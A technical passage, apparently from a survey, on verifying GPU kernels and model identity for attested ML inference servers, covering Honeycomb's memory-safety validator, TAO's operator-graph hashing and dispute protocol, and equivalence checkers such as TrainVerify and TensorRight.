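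The preconditions don't have to come from a trusted source. If they are too weak, the proof fails, and if they are too strict, Honeycomb blocks some safe launches.

The validator has to recover the formula from 17 machine instructions, in which a single 64-bit addition appears as two 32-bit ones. The kernel also loads the block size from memory, which would normally rule out this kind of analysis because the multiplier has to be constant. The validator accepts the block size as a constant because it is in read-only memory and can't change while the kernel runs.

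The analysis ignores the test against `n`, because the validator doesn't track the conditions under which an instruction runs. It bounds the addresses of all 32,768 threads even if `n` is 10. This is safe but conservative, since Honeycomb would reject an attempt to fill ten places at the end of the region.

Suppose the last line of the kernel were `base[idx[tid]] = b`, where `idx` is another array and `tid` is the thread's index. The address now depends on a value stored in memory. The validator doesn't track such values, so the developer has to add a run-time check. For example, the developer could replace `idx[tid]` with the smaller of `idx[tid]` and 32,767, treating both as unsigned. This makes the highest possible address `base` + 131,068 again.

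Such checks can slow a program when they run in an inner loop. The scientific benchmark lavaMD ran 19% slower with them, mostly because of a single check. Moving that check to the outer loop removed the slowdown, but the validator can't yet recognise a check there.

### Controlling the launch

Honeycomb denies applications direct access to the GPU's command queue, so they cannot send kernels to the GPU without validation. Without this restriction, a program could bypass the validator, just as it could bypass a loader that runs inside the server process.

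Each application runs in a confidential virtual machine that uses SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to TDX. A small security monitor runs in the same virtual machine, at a higher privilege level than the guest operating system. When the application loads a GPU binary, the monitor validates the kernels and copies them to memory that the application can't change. When the application launches a kernel, the monitor checks the preconditions and then queues the launch.

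A second monitor runs beneath the GPU driver, in a separate virtual machine. It records which application owns each page of GPU memory and stops the driver from giving two applications access to the same private page, so customers don't have to trust the driver either.

A remote verifier's allowlist would need hashes for the monitors and the validator, but not for the kernels. The application's attestation covers the first monitor, and the second monitor has its own key pair for attestation. In the prototype, the driver's virtual machine didn't yet run under SEV-SNP because Mai and colleagues had trouble passing the GPU through to it.

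### What the tests measured

Mai and colleagues ran 23 applications on an AMD RX6900XT, a consumer graphics card. The applications included 19 scientific benchmarks, image classification with ResNet18, inference with the language model BERT, and training with NanoGPT, a small implementation of GPT. ResNet18 and BERT needed no run-time checks. NanoGPT needed 44 checks, in sorting kernels that took less than 0.02% of the running time.

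The paper's summary gives an overhead of about 2% for both language models, but its detailed results give 2% for BERT and none for NanoGPT. Both models spend most of their time on matrix multiplication, whose regular memory accesses suit the validator. Across all the applications, running time ranged from 11% shorter to 27% longer than with AMD's ordinary software.

Validation itself took at most about 30 milliseconds per kernel. Launching an empty kernel took 25.06 microseconds, compared with 13.15 normally. If a server launched 300 small kernels for each word it generated, this would add about 3.6 milliseconds per word, unless the launches overlapped with other work.

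The trusted code has 82,738 lines, making it 18 times smaller than the relevant parts of Linux. It is about 23 times smaller if the comparison includes AMD's user-space GPU libraries, which an ordinary system also relies on. The validator has 12,299 lines. Mai and colleagues kept it small by leaving out a theorem prover, since Z3, a widely used one, has about 525,000 lines.

These figures understate the work of adapting the software. The NanoGPT application needed 1,529 preconditions, so Mai and colleagues wrote a script to generate the repetitive ones. Patching PyTorch to use the validated kernels was harder, and they eventually modified the software that loads kernels instead.

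### Why this suits autotuned code

Suppose an autotuner decided to run `fill` with 256 blocks of 128 threads. The address would become $\text{base} + 512g + 4t$, and its largest value would be

$$\text{base} + 512 \times 255 + 4 \times 127 = \text{base} + 131{,}068,$$

exactly as before. If the compiler writes the block size into the machine code, the two versions have different hashes, but the same argument shows that both are safe. For a model with forty kernels and three candidates for each, the verifier needs no list of the 120 kernels, let alone of the $3^{40}$ combinations.

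Mai and colleagues don't discuss autotuning, so this is an inference from how the validator works. Their matrix-multiplication tests support it. AMD's rocBLAS library uses different kernels for different matrix sizes, and the kernels they tested passed without added checks. The largest kernel had 11,297 instructions.

An autotuner could still pick a variant that the validator can't interpret. In one benchmark, the compiler had turned the expression `-1-bx` into an equivalent single instruction that flips every bit of `bx`. The validator couldn't interpret that instruction, so Mai and colleagues had to rewrite the source code. A server could avoid picking such a variant by validating every candidate before timing it, which would take 3.6 seconds for 120 candidates at 30 milliseconds each.

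### Wrong answers in the right place

If somebody changed `fill` to write zero instead of `b`, the kernel would still pass because every address would stay the same. The attacker who replaced the compiled file for `relu(x @ W + b)` would also succeed if the malicious kernel wrote its wrong answers to permitted memory. So would a company that skipped every second layer of a model. Ruling out these attacks requires checking what the code computes, which TrainVerify and kernel equivalence checkers are designed to do.

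Honeycomb's privacy protection also doesn't separate customers' data within a single application. A language-model server usually handles several customers' requests in one process, so their data would share one private region. A malicious kernel could copy one customer's text into another's answer without accessing memory outside that region.

Memory safety alone is a weak reason to approve a kernel on an attested model server. If a confidential virtual machine has the whole GPU to itself, there is no other application to protect. The check would still stop a bad kernel from altering other kernels' code or arguments, so it is a useful addition to a stronger policy.

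### Reading NVIDIA's machine code

Honeycomb's validator reads only AMD code, while NVIDIA's GPUs run a machine language called SASS. NVIDIA's *CUDA Binary Utilities* describes tools that disassemble SASS and points to a list of instructions for each architecture. But a validator needs to know exactly what every instruction does, and *NVLift* (Wan, Tan and Tian, 2026) reports that SASS "remains largely undocumented".

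Some instructions also use registers that they don't name. For example, a matrix instruction on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs names four registers but accesses 164 (Zhao, Pu and colleagues, *CuLifter*, 2026). A validator that missed the other 160 could keep using a register's old value after the instruction had changed it, and so calculate the wrong address.

CuLifter translates SASS into LLVM's intermediate form, which many existing analysis tools can read. It translated all 11,977 kernels in its tests, including some from NVIDIA's closed-source libraries. Of the 3,584 whose results Zhao and colleagues could check, 96.3% ran correctly after translation. This is impressive for a reverse-engineered language, but a security check has to meet a higher standard, because an attacker could search for an instruction that CuLifter misinterprets and use it to hide an illegal address.

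The documentation is improving. *EoSS*, a paper conditionally accepted for a 2027 conference, provides tested instruction sets for seven NVIDIA architectures, from Volta to Blackwell. But controlling launches may still be difficult, because NVIDIA's CUDA runtime and user-mode driver are closed. Mai and colleagues relied on the source code of AMD's driver to model how the GPU should start up. Developers of a similar monitor for NVIDIA GPUs would have to work out for themselves which commands launch a kernel.

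### Checks on PTX and CUDA source

PTX, which NVIDIA's software translates into SASS, is fully documented. *Guardian* (Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues, 2024) confines kernels by rewriting their PTX, without proving anything about the original code. It gives each application a partition of GPU memory whose size is a power of two, and adds two bitwise instructions before every load and store. The first keeps only the address's offset within a partition, and the second adds the start of the application's own partition.

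For example, suppose an application has a 16 MB partition starting at hexadecimal address 7fa2d0000000, and its kernel tries to write to another application's memory at 7fa1d0000010. The two instructions compute

$$(\mathtt{7fa1d0000010} \;\text{AND}\; \mathtt{ffffff}) \;\text{OR}\; \mathtt{7fa2d0000000} = \mathtt{7fa2d0000010},$$

so the write lands in the application's own partition. It may corrupt the application's data, but it can't harm anyone else's. A separate process has sole access to the GPU and launches only rewritten kernels. With the machine-learning frameworks Caffe and PyTorch, the average overhead was 9%.

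Guardian handles memory addresses that depend on stored numbers without the developer's help, which Honeycomb needs. Neither system stops a kernel from overrunning one array into another within the same application. *CuSafe*, by Lu, Zhang and colleagues, deals with that problem by checking each buffer's bounds at run time.

Triton produces PTX before it produces a cubin, so a measured program could add Guardian's instructions to the PTX and finish the compilation itself. The verifier would still have to trust NVIDIA's closed-source assembler, because the GPU runs the SASS that the assembler produces, not the PTX that Guardian rewrote. Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *WarpGuard* that a policy at the PTX level can miss details that are set during assembly, such as whether a function's return address is in a register or in memory that a bug could overwrite. WarpGuard therefore checks returns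 and indirect jumps in the SASS, including in cubins from Triton. But it assumes that the binary is faulty rather than malicious, so it wouldn't stop an attacker who planted a kernel.

Other recent work proves the safety of CUDA source code. *ProofWright* (2025) reports automatic proofs of memory safety and freedom from data races for 74% of a set of kernels written by a language model. *KernelArmor* (Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to the features that fast kernels use, such as tensor cores. A language model writes the annotations for each proof, and a conventional verifier called VerCors checks them. Nobody has to trust the language model, because KernelArmor also confirms that the model changed only the annotations.

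KernelArmor proved only 11.4% of 740 implementations safe and reported potential bugs in 78.6%. More than half of the potential bugs were integer overflows, many of which occur only with extremely large inputs. One pooling kernel multiplies two sizes as 32-bit numbers, and the result overflows if they are 65,536 and 32,768. A verifier that required safety on every possible input would therefore reject many legitimate kernels. Honeycomb's launch-time preconditions are more practical because they can limit a kernel to the sizes for which its proof holds.

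The proofs are also slow and depend on a lot of trusted software. When Chatterjee and colleagues used KernelArmor to check kernels as an AI agent optimised them, the median check took 12 minutes. VerCors relies on Z3, a theorem prover that Mai and colleagues avoided because of its size. All 77 optimisation runs still ended with a verified kernel, at 99% of the speed-up the agent achieved without the checks, so a builder could reasonably use KernelArmor before release. But KernelArmor reads CUDA source, not the Triton code that torch.compile generates, and customers would still need to trust the compiler that turned the verified source into a binary.

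## TAO: committing to an operator graph instead of compiled code

A kernel that writes wrong answers to permitted memory passes Honeycomb's check. A verifier who cares about the answers could instead approve the model's operator graph, which exists before the compiler fuses operators or the autotuner picks a kernel. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes how to hash such a graph and how to check results that differ slightly between GPUs.

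TAO settles disputes about inference that a customer has paid someone else to run. It is not an attestation system and uses no trusted hardware. Yao and colleagues present it partly as an alternative to confidential computing, which they criticise for making customers trust a single hardware vendor. They do not propose using TAO's graph hash in an attestation allowlist; that use is inferred from how the hash works.

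### How TAO identifies a model

The model's owner first traces it in PyTorch to get a graph in topological order, which means that every operator comes after the ones whose results it uses. TAO then writes a "signature" for each node $n$. This is a description of the node, not a cryptographic signature:

$$\sigma(n) = \text{canon}(\text{name}, \text{op}, \text{target}, \text{args}, \text{kwargs})$$

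Here "canon" means a standard way of writing the five fields as bytes. They match the fields of a node in PyTorch's graph format, which the *torch.export IR Specification* (2023) defines. The name is a label, "op" is the kind of node (such as an input or a function call), and the target is the function the node calls. The last two fields hold the function's arguments. Since the arguments include the names of earlier nodes, the signatures also record how the operators connect.

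TAO hashes each signature with SHA-256 and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree with a single root $r_g$, as fs-verity does with the blocks of a file. A separate tree for the weights has the root $r_w$. Each of its leaves covers one tensor's raw bytes, number format, shape and memory layout, and the leaves are in alphabetical order by tensor name.

The tree lets someone prove that an operator belongs to the graph without sending the whole graph. The largest graphs tested had about 5,000 operators, so a proof would need 13 hashes if the tree combines hashes in pairs.

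When the company running the model returns an answer $y$ to an input $x$, it also publishes a commitment:

$$C_0 = H(r_w \,\|\, r_g \,\|\, H(x) \,\|\, H(y) \,\|\, \text{meta})$$

The last item covers the type of device, the kernel versions, the number formats and the time allowed for a challenge. The commitment ties the answer to a particular model, but it doesn't prove that the company ran that model. TAO relies on the chance that somebody else will rerun the request and dispute the answer.

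### A two-layer network by hand

Consider a network whose first layer computes `relu(linear(x, W1, b1))` and whose second layer multiplies the result by another matrix, `W2`. In PyTorch's exported format it has eight nodes, all with empty kwargs:

| Node | Name | Op | Target | Args |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `w1` | input | `w1` | none |
| 2 | `b1` | input | `b1` | none |
| 3 | `w2` | input | `w2` | none |
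| 4 | `x` | input | `x` | none |
| 5 | `linear` | function call | `aten.linear` | `x`, `w1`, `b1` |
| 6 | `relu` | function call | `aten.relu` | `linear` |
| 7 | `linear_1` | function call | `aten.linear` | `relu`, `w2` |
| 8 | `output` | output | `output` | `linear_1` |

Let $h_i$ be the hash of node $i$'s signature. Hashing in pairs gives

$$r_g = H\big(H(H(h_1\|h_2)\,\|\,H(h_3\|h_4))\;\|\;H(H(h_5\|h_6)\,\|\,H(h_7\|h_8))\big).$$

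A change to any signature changes the root. Four small edits show how this differs from a change to what the network computes:

| Edit | Signatures affected | $r_g$ | $r_w$ | Different function? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename node 6 from `relu` to `act` | 6 and 7 | Changes | Same | No |
| Replace ReLU with GELU, but keep the node's name | 6 | Changes | Same | Yes |
| Fuse nodes 5 and 6 | 5, 6 and 7 | Changes | Same | No, apart from rounding |
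| Replace `W1` with other weights of the same shape | None | Same | Changes | Yes |

Renaming node 6 also changes node 7, because node 7 has `relu` among its arguments. The root changes even though the network still computes the same thing, so the change is a false alarm.

Fusion also causes a false alarm, so the server has to capture the graph before the compiler optimizes it. A fused graph depends on the compiler's version and perhaps on the autotuner's choices. The unfused graph is the same for all $3^{40}$ kernel combinations in the earlier example, so the allowlist needs only one entry for it.

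The last row shows that $r_g$ identifies an architecture but not a model. Every fine-tuned version of a model has the same graph, and so does a copy with random weights. A verifier who wants to know which model answered needs both roots. A company that serves eight fine-tuned versions on five types of GPU would need one graph hash and eight weight hashes, compared with 13 hashes for TensorRT's stripped engines.

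The five fields also leave out the tensors' shapes and number formats, which PyTorch keeps in a separate metadata field. Halving the hidden layer's width by shrinking `W1`, `b1` and `W2` would not change any of the eight signatures. TAO would still detect the change, because the weight hashes cover shapes. A verifier who approves graphs without weights should add shapes and number formats to the signature, but not the whole metadata field, because it also contains stack traces with the file names and line numbers of the source code.

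### Names and order

The simplest way to avoid false alarms about names is to replace each name with the node's position, so that `relu` becomes `n6` wherever it appears. This loses little, because the ONNX specification describes a node's name as "for diagnostic purposes only". A weight's name, however, connects the graph to a tensor in the other tree, so if the verifier renumbers the weights in one tree, it has to renumber them in both.

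The order of the operators is a bigger problem. A transformer layer usually begins with three matrix multiplications that share an input and don't depend on each other, so they can be listed in any of six orders. A model with 32 such layers has at least $6^{32}$, or about $8 \times 10^{24}$, valid topological orders. Tracing one program twice should give the same order, because the tracer follows the program. But two programmers who wrote the three multiplications in different orders would get different roots for the same architecture.

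In TAO this doesn't matter, because everyone uses the operator order that the owner committed to. A verifier who wanted to recognise the same architecture written in different source code would need a rule for breaking ties, such as putting the operator with the alphabetically first weight first. XLA uses a similar rule on a small scale. TensorFlow's *HloPrintOptions::Fingerprint() canonicalizes computations by sorting them by names* describes a change that sorts computations by name in the text from which XLA computes a graph's fingerprint.

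### Two kinds of tolerance

A GPU can compute an approved graph incorrectly, so TAO checks the result. Because correct kernels can round differently, it accepts any result within a tolerance that depends on the operator.

One tolerance comes from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, a single addition or multiplication has a relative error of at most $u = 2^{-24}$. If a kernel adds $n$ numbers one after another, the computed sum $\hat{s}$ satisfies

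$$|\hat{s} - s| \le \gamma_{n-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i|, \qquad \gamma_k = \frac{ku}{1-ku}.$$

For 4,096 numbers whose absolute values total 1,000, this allows an error of about 0.244. Actual errors are usually far smaller because upward and downward roundings partly cancel. TAO therefore uses a probabilistic version, which assumes that rounding errors are independent and average zero. It replaces $\gamma_k$ with roughly $4u\sqrt{k}$ and holds at least 99.93% of the time if the assumption is right. The allowed error in the example drops to about 0.015.

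Yao and colleagues derived the other tolerance from measurements. They ran 50 inputs per model on four NVIDIA GPUs (the RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100) and compared each operator's outputs between every pair of GPUs. They recorded percentiles of the differences, such as the values that 50% and 99% of them stay below. For each percentile, they set the threshold at three times the largest value found across all GPU pairs and inputs, to leave a safety margin. An output's errors must stay under the threshold at every percentile, so an attacker can't apply the allowance for a few unusually large errors to every number in a tensor.

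In the two language models, BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds. For 80% of BERT-large's operators, the average error was at most $10^{-6}$, while most theoretical bounds were around $10^{-3}$. In the image classifier ResNet-152, however, measured errors and theoretical bounds were both around $10^{-5}$.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operator

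TAO is designed mainly for open models, because a challenger needs the weights and comparable hardware to run a request again. If the challenger's answer differs from the company's by more than the measured threshold, a coordinator freezes the company's deposit and a dispute begins:

1. The company splits the graph into several consecutive slices. For each slice it publishes hashes of the tensors that go in and come out, with Merkle proofs that the operators and weights belong to the committed model.
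2. The challenger recomputes the slices and picks the first one whose outputs exceed the thresholds. By doing so, the challenger accepts the results of the earlier slices, and therefore the inputs to this one.
3. The two sides repeat this within the chosen slice until only one operator is left.

Disputes took 11 to 13 rounds when each round split the graph in two. For BERT-large, splitting it into 12 or more slices per round reduced this to about three rounds. Over a whole dispute, a challenger did between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much computation as running the model once.

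Both sides now agree on the inputs to the remaining operator. If the company's output breaks the theoretical bound, checking that one operator settles the dispute. If it doesn't, a committee runs the operator and votes on whether the output meets the tighter measured thresholds. TAO assumes that most of the committee is honest.

The coordinator in the prototype was a set of programs on an Ethereum test network, though a trusted central service could do the same job. Either way, TAO discourages cheating but doesn't prevent it. If cheating saves a company one dollar per answer and others check 5% of its answers, the penalty has to exceed about $20 to make honesty more profitable. An attested server could instead refuse to load the wrong model.

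### Speed and attacks

Yao and colleagues tested TAO on ResNet-152, BERT-large, Qwen3-8B and the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-5. Over 100 inputs, normal operation of Qwen3-8B took 0.3% longer with TAO's settings, which turn on deterministic options in PyTorch and NVIDIA's libraries. This figure doesn't include time spent on disputes.

The 0.3% figure is also for 32-bit arithmetic. Commercial services usually run language models in 16 bits or fewer, so switching to 32 bits to match the test would probably slow them down by much more than 0.3%. Yao and colleagues allow other precisions if the owner declares them and recalibrates the thresholds.

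They attacked three of the four models, leaving out Stable Diffusion. The attacker knew the weights and the thresholds, and tried to make the model predict a chosen wrong class or word by adding small changes to its intermediate tensors. Every change had to stay within the tolerance. The table gives the highest success rate for any group of targets:

| Tolerance | ResNet-152 | BERT-large | Qwen3-8B |
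|---|---|---|---|
| Measured thresholds, even when three times looser | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Probabilistic bound | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Worst-case bound | 0% | 58.6% | 12.6% |

The worst-case bound is clearly too loose to use alone. With the measured thresholds, TAO also raised no disputes in 1,000 honest runs.

The 0% for Qwen3-8B is less reassuring than it looks, because the attacker's targets were mostly unlikely words. A language model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit. Even for the targets closest to the model's own choice, failed attacks narrowed the score gap by an average of 0.77, or 4.2%, which implies a typical gap of about 18. A language model's two best candidates are often much closer than that. If their scores differ by 0.77, the second word is a little under half as likely as the first, so an attacker could presumably swap one plausible word for another. Even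 without an attack, different GPUs can produce different words when scores are nearly tied, and Yao and colleagues suggest committing to a tie-break rule in advance.

### Putting the graph hash into an attestation report

An attested server could use TAO's graph hash without the dispute procedure. Before compiling the model, measured software would capture the graph, compute both roots and record them in a run-time register. The verifier would then check them against its allowlist.

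The software that captures the graph must itself be measured, since a tampered program could hash the approved graph and compile another. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a TDX virtual machine with an H100 in which trusted software measures an operation, such as fine-tuning or a chat session, along with its inputs and outputs. The signed quote covers those measurements and the GPU's attestation. Common operations took less than 11% longer. Hashing an operator graph would be one more measurement of this type.

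Large models have many gigabytes of weights to hash. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes hashing them in parallel on the GPU and combining the result with TDX attestation.

The measured software also has to control every step between the capture and the compiler. PyTorch's *torch.export* (2025) explains how a developer can supply rules for replacing operators with simpler ones. One of its examples replaces a convolution with a convolution whose result is doubled. An attacker who added such a rule after the server had hashed the graph would change the model without changing either root.

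A malicious kernel in the compile cache would also leave both roots unchanged, so the verifier has to trust the measured compiler and the loader, or ask for a proof that the kernels implement the graph. An auditor could instead repeat an occasional request and check that the results agree within TAO's tolerances, which takes less computation than a proof.

Fusion makes it harder to trace a fault this way. TAO permits fusion because fusion only changes the rounding, but a fused kernel never writes its intermediate results to memory. To publish them, the server would have to run the operators again separately, and a fault in the fused kernel might not appear in that rerun. The audit could still compare results at the boundaries of each fused kernel, but it would need thresholds calibrated for the whole group of operators.

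### Where graph capture falls short

PyTorch and ONNX both allow custom operators, and a graph can include an operator's name and arguments without its definition. A node that calls `mylib.fast_attention` has the same hash whatever code `mylib` contains. The verifier could ban such operators, but this might rule out some of the fastest kernels. If it allows them, it should require `mylib` to be part of the measured disk image. TAO would also need a new rounding rule for each custom operator, since its existing rules cover about 36 common operator types.

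ONNX partly solves this with functions, which are operators whose bodies are written in simpler operators. The verifier can read the body to see what the operator should compute. But a runtime may use its own kernel instead of the body, so the verifier still has to check or trust that kernel.

Graph breaks cause a different problem, because a verifier who approved each graph separately wouldn't know whether the Python code between the graphs called them in the right order or changed a tensor along the way. The export function instead stops with an error when it reaches code it can't trace. The developer then has to rewrite that code, for example by replacing an if-statement with an operator that contains both branches, but the result is a single graph that covers the whole traced function.

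Exported graphs have fixed input sizes by default. A developer can specify a range for a size instead, so one entry could cover every prompt of up to 4,096 tokens. PyTorch generates names for these variable sizes, and the names aren't stable. In one example, a size is `s0` in the explanation but `s24` in the printed graph. The canonical form would need standard names for the sizes as well as the nodes, and it should include the permitted ranges.

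Quantization stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, which saves memory but changes the answers. TAO treats undeclared quantization as cheating, and a declared version as a separate model with its own thresholds. An allowlist should do the same, so a model offered in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions would need three entries. This is another reason to add number formats to the signature, since a linear operator could otherwise have the same five fields in all three versions.

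Models too large for one GPU need sharding, in which each GPU does part of the work. For example, ONNX's *Multi-Device Configurations* splits a matrix with 1,024 rows among four devices, each holding 256 rows. ONNX adds the sharding plan to the original graph as annotations. The annotations are only hints, and the runtime inserts the transfers between devices itself.

If the hash leaves out the annotations, one entry covers any number of GPUs but not the transfers between them, where a mistake could lose or mix up data. The verifier could instead approve the graph that each GPU runs, with its transfers. Supporting the same model on one, two, four or eight GPUs could then take up to 15 entries.

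The graph leaves out much of what determines an answer. The server splits the prompt into tokens, may add hidden instructions, picks each next token by some rule, and decides which model handles the request. A company could load the large model that its customers paid for, report the correct roots, and send most requests to a cheaper model on another machine. TAO's commitment includes hashes of each input and output, so a challenger could expose the substitution. An attested server would need measured serving software, and its customers would have to send their requests over a connection that ends inside the attested virtual machine.

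### How exact the approved architecture should be

The strictest policy is to approve one exact graph. This is easy to check, but the graph depends on how PyTorch represents the model. PyTorch offers three levels of detail, with about 3,000, 2,000 and 180 possible operators. At the most basic level, for instance, `conv2d` becomes the more general `convolution`. The same model can therefore have three different roots, so the allowlist has to specify the level, the rules for replacing operators and probably the PyTorch version.

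A looser policy is a template with some permitted variants. Suppose a template describes 32 identical layers and allows three activation functions and two ways of normalizing the data. There are six possible graphs, so the verifier can list their hashes. If the combination could vary between layers, there would be $6^{32}$ graphs, too many to list, so the verifier would need to receive the graph itself and run a program to compare it with the template. This should be quick, because a graph without its weights has only a few thousand nodes.

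A dishonest company can run any variant that the template allows. If the template doesn't fix the number of layers, the company could skip every second one, and if it doesn't fix the widths, the company could run a much smaller model. A customer who has paid for a particular model should therefore insist on the exact graph and weights.

Templates are more useful to an auditor confirming a general claim about a model, such as that it is a plain transformer with no extra branches. Chantasantitam and colleagues call this kind of check property attestation. The verifier gets acceptable reference values from a trusted authority and doesn't need to know the exact configuration. If the architecture were secret, the authority could inspect the graph privately and publish only its hash. But a competitor could identify a small template by hashing every variant until one matched, unless the authority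 mixed a secret random number into the hash.

### Choosing a format

The natural format for the graph depends on the compiler. TensorRT often reads ONNX, XLA receives models in StableHLO, and AOTInductor compiles graphs from torch.export. Converting to another format just for the allowlist would add one more program that the verifier has to trust.

| | ONNX | StableHLO | torch.export |
|---|---|---|---|
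| Where the weights usually are | In the model file or separate files | Outside the graph, as inputs | Outside the graph, in their own folder |
| What stays stable | The meaning of each published stable operator | The meaning of portable files, for a fixed number of years | Depends on the operator level and PyTorch version |

StableHLO is the best of the three for an allowlist that has to last. It has about 100 operators, all with written definitions, and OpenXLA provides a reference interpreter that can run a graph independently of XLA's GPU compiler. According to OpenXLA's *StableHLO Compatibility*, a file in the portable format keeps its meaning in versions of the software up to five years newer, and in versions up to two years older unless it uses newer features.

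But the guarantee covers a file's meaning, not its bytes, so a newer version could write the same graph as different bytes. A verifier should hash the published file itself, or pin the version that writes it. OpenXLA also excludes numerical accuracy from the guarantee, because the accuracy of some operators depends on the compiler. A StableHLO graph would therefore need thresholds like TAO's before anyone could use it to judge outputs.

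ONNX graphs are fairly durable too, because a model lists the version of each operator set it uses and the meaning of a stable operator can't change after publication. If the weights are in separate files, the model can include a SHA-1 hash for them. That hash is optional, and attackers can construct two different files with the same SHA-1 value, so the verifier should compute its own SHA-256 hashes.

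For a service built on PyTorch, torch.export is still the most convenient choice. PyTorch's *PT2 Archive Spec* (2025) describes a `.pt2` package that stores the graph, weights and any compiled cubins in separate folders. A verifier could approve the graph and weights from one package and assess the cubins separately. It should also hash the folder of constants, which can hold tensors and custom objects that affect the result but are in neither the graph file nor the weights.

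## TrainVerify and kernel equivalence checkers: linking compiled code to an approved graph

A verifier who has approved an operator graph still doesn't know whether the server's kernels compute it. Translation validation checks this by comparing the output of one compilation with its input and showing that both compute the same function. This is more modest than proving that the compiler always works correctly, which would be hard for XLA and PyTorch's compilers because they are very large and change with every release. Compiler bugs that the model never triggers don't affect the result, and a wrong kernel fails the check whether it came from a bug or an attacker.

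Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman named translation validation in a 1998 paper. According to *ForTress* (2026), which is about translating Fortran into Python, George Necula applied the method to an optimizing compiler in 2000 by comparing programs before and after each optimization. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) applies it to LLVM, which both Triton and XLA use to generate code. Several tools cover parts of the path from an approved graph to machine code, but none covers all of it.

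### TrainVerify: dividing a model among GPUs

TAO's graph hash doesn't cover how a server divides a large model among its GPUs. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) checks this division, though for training rather than for serving requests. It takes a graph of the model as written for one device, a graph of the plan that spreads it over many, and a record, called lineage, of how each tensor in the plan relates to one in the original model. For example, a tensor in the plan might be the top half of the original tensor, or one of two parts that add up to it.

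Suppose a layer multiplies the row $(a_1, a_2)$ by the column $(b_1, b_2)$. One GPU computes $r_0 = a_1b_1$, another computes $r_1 = a_2b_2$, and a communication step called an all-reduce gives both GPUs the sum. TrainVerify treats the inputs as symbols and uses the theorem prover Z3 to check whether $r_0 + r_1$ equals the original result for all real numbers. If the plan left out the all-reduce, the first GPU would continue with only $a_1b_1$, and Z3 would find inputs for which the answers differ.

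Z3 cannot handle a whole language model at once, so TrainVerify cuts both graphs into matching stages and checks them in parallel. It also shrinks the tensors. Every entry of a matrix product comes from the same formula applied to a different row and column, so a proof for small matrices carries over to large ones. Lu and colleagues prove that this works for the types of operator they check. The shrunken matrices must still have an inner dimension of at least two, because with only one term, an error in the addition would go undetected.

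On a 32-core machine with 1.34 TB of memory, TrainVerify took about 12 minutes to check a plan for Llama3-8B on 512 GPUs. It took 8 hours for Llama3-405B on 8,192 GPUs and 9 hours for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 GPUs. Lu and colleagues also recreated 14 real bugs from three training frameworks, and TrainVerify caught each one within a minute.

TrainVerify assumes that the kernels and communication libraries implement their operators correctly. Both graphs it compares come from the nnScaler framework, so a mistake in how nnScaler reads the model's source could presumably appear in both and go unnoticed. Users can also configure TrainVerify to ignore deliberate approximations. For example, engineers training models such as DeepSeek-V3 often limit which machines can process a given token, and TrainVerify can replace this restricted routing with the unrestricted version before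 comparing the graphs. A plan can therefore pass even though it computes something slightly different, so a verifier would need to see the list of exceptions.

Lu and colleagues don't discuss serving, but the method should extend to it because each training step includes a forward pass. A verifier could then approve one graph for a model and accept any split of it across GPUs that is proven equivalent, instead of listing up to 15 graphs for different numbers of GPUs.

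### Rewrites within a graph

Compilers also rewrite the graph itself. XLA's algebraic simplifier has hundreds of rules for replacing one group of operators with a more efficient one. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proves such rules correct for tensors of any size and any number of dimensions.

A rule can hold for one-dimensional tensors but fail for two-dimensional ones. One rule in the TensorRight paper compares two ways of selecting part of a tensor, each followed by a step that sets every element to zero if all its indices are 1 or more. In one dimension, only the element at index 0 keeps its value, so the two sides agree. In two dimensions, the whole first row and column keep their values, and the two sides differ there. TensorRight calculates how many dimensions it must check to rule out new failures in higher dimensions, then uses Z3 to check every case up to that number.

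Arora and colleagues could express 121 of 175 XLA rules in TensorRight's language and proved 115 of them, nearly all within a second. The language can't express operators that depend on memory layout, such as reshape. The proofs apply to the rules as Arora and colleagues wrote them, so XLA's own code could still contain a mistake. TensorRight gives a verifier more reason to trust XLA, but it doesn't check what XLA did to a particular model.

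Equality saturation can show that two graphs are equivalent. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) describes how it works. A program puts both graphs into one data structure and repeatedly applies rewrite rules, grouping expressions that the rules show to be equal. If the outputs of the two graphs end up in the same group, the graphs are equivalent. If they don't, the graphs may still be equivalent, because the program may lack a rule it needs. The rules that TensorRight has proved would be a good starting set.

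*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) compares versions of a model written in different frameworks and looks for new rules during the comparison. This might help a verifier who has approved a model in one format, such as ONNX, when the server compiles it from another.

### A fused multiply-and-add

A very small graph shows what these proofs establish. The unfused version has two operators, $t = xy$ and then $\text{out} = t + z$. The fused version uses a single GPU instruction that multiplies and adds together. With symbols for inputs, the difference between the outputs is

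$$\big((xy) + z\big) - (xy + z) = 0,$$

so the two graphs agree for all real numbers.

Now suppose a faulty compiler adds $z$ too early and computes $x(y + z)$. The difference becomes

$$x(y + z) - (xy + z) = z(x - 1).$$

This isn't zero in general, so the proof fails. But it is zero whenever $x = 1$ or $z = 0$, so a test using only such inputs would miss the fault.

*Mirage* (2024) is a system that searches for faster versions of tensor programs. It checks its candidates with random numbers in a finite field, where arithmetic wraps around at a prime and nothing is rounded. Modulo 101, a random choice of $x$ and $z$ would miss this fault about 2% of the time, and five independent choices would all miss it about three times in a billion. The check is quick, but it works only for a restricted class of programs. A verifier would have to pick the random numbers after the kernel was final, so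 that an attacker couldn't design a kernel to pass.

On a real GPU, even the correct versions can give different results, because the unfused version rounds twice and the fused one rounds once. For example, if $x = 3$, $y = 683$ and $z = -2048$ in 16-bit floating point, the exact product $xy$ is 2049. The unfused version rounds this to 2048 before adding $z$ and gives 0, while the fused version adds $z$ to the exact product and gives 1.

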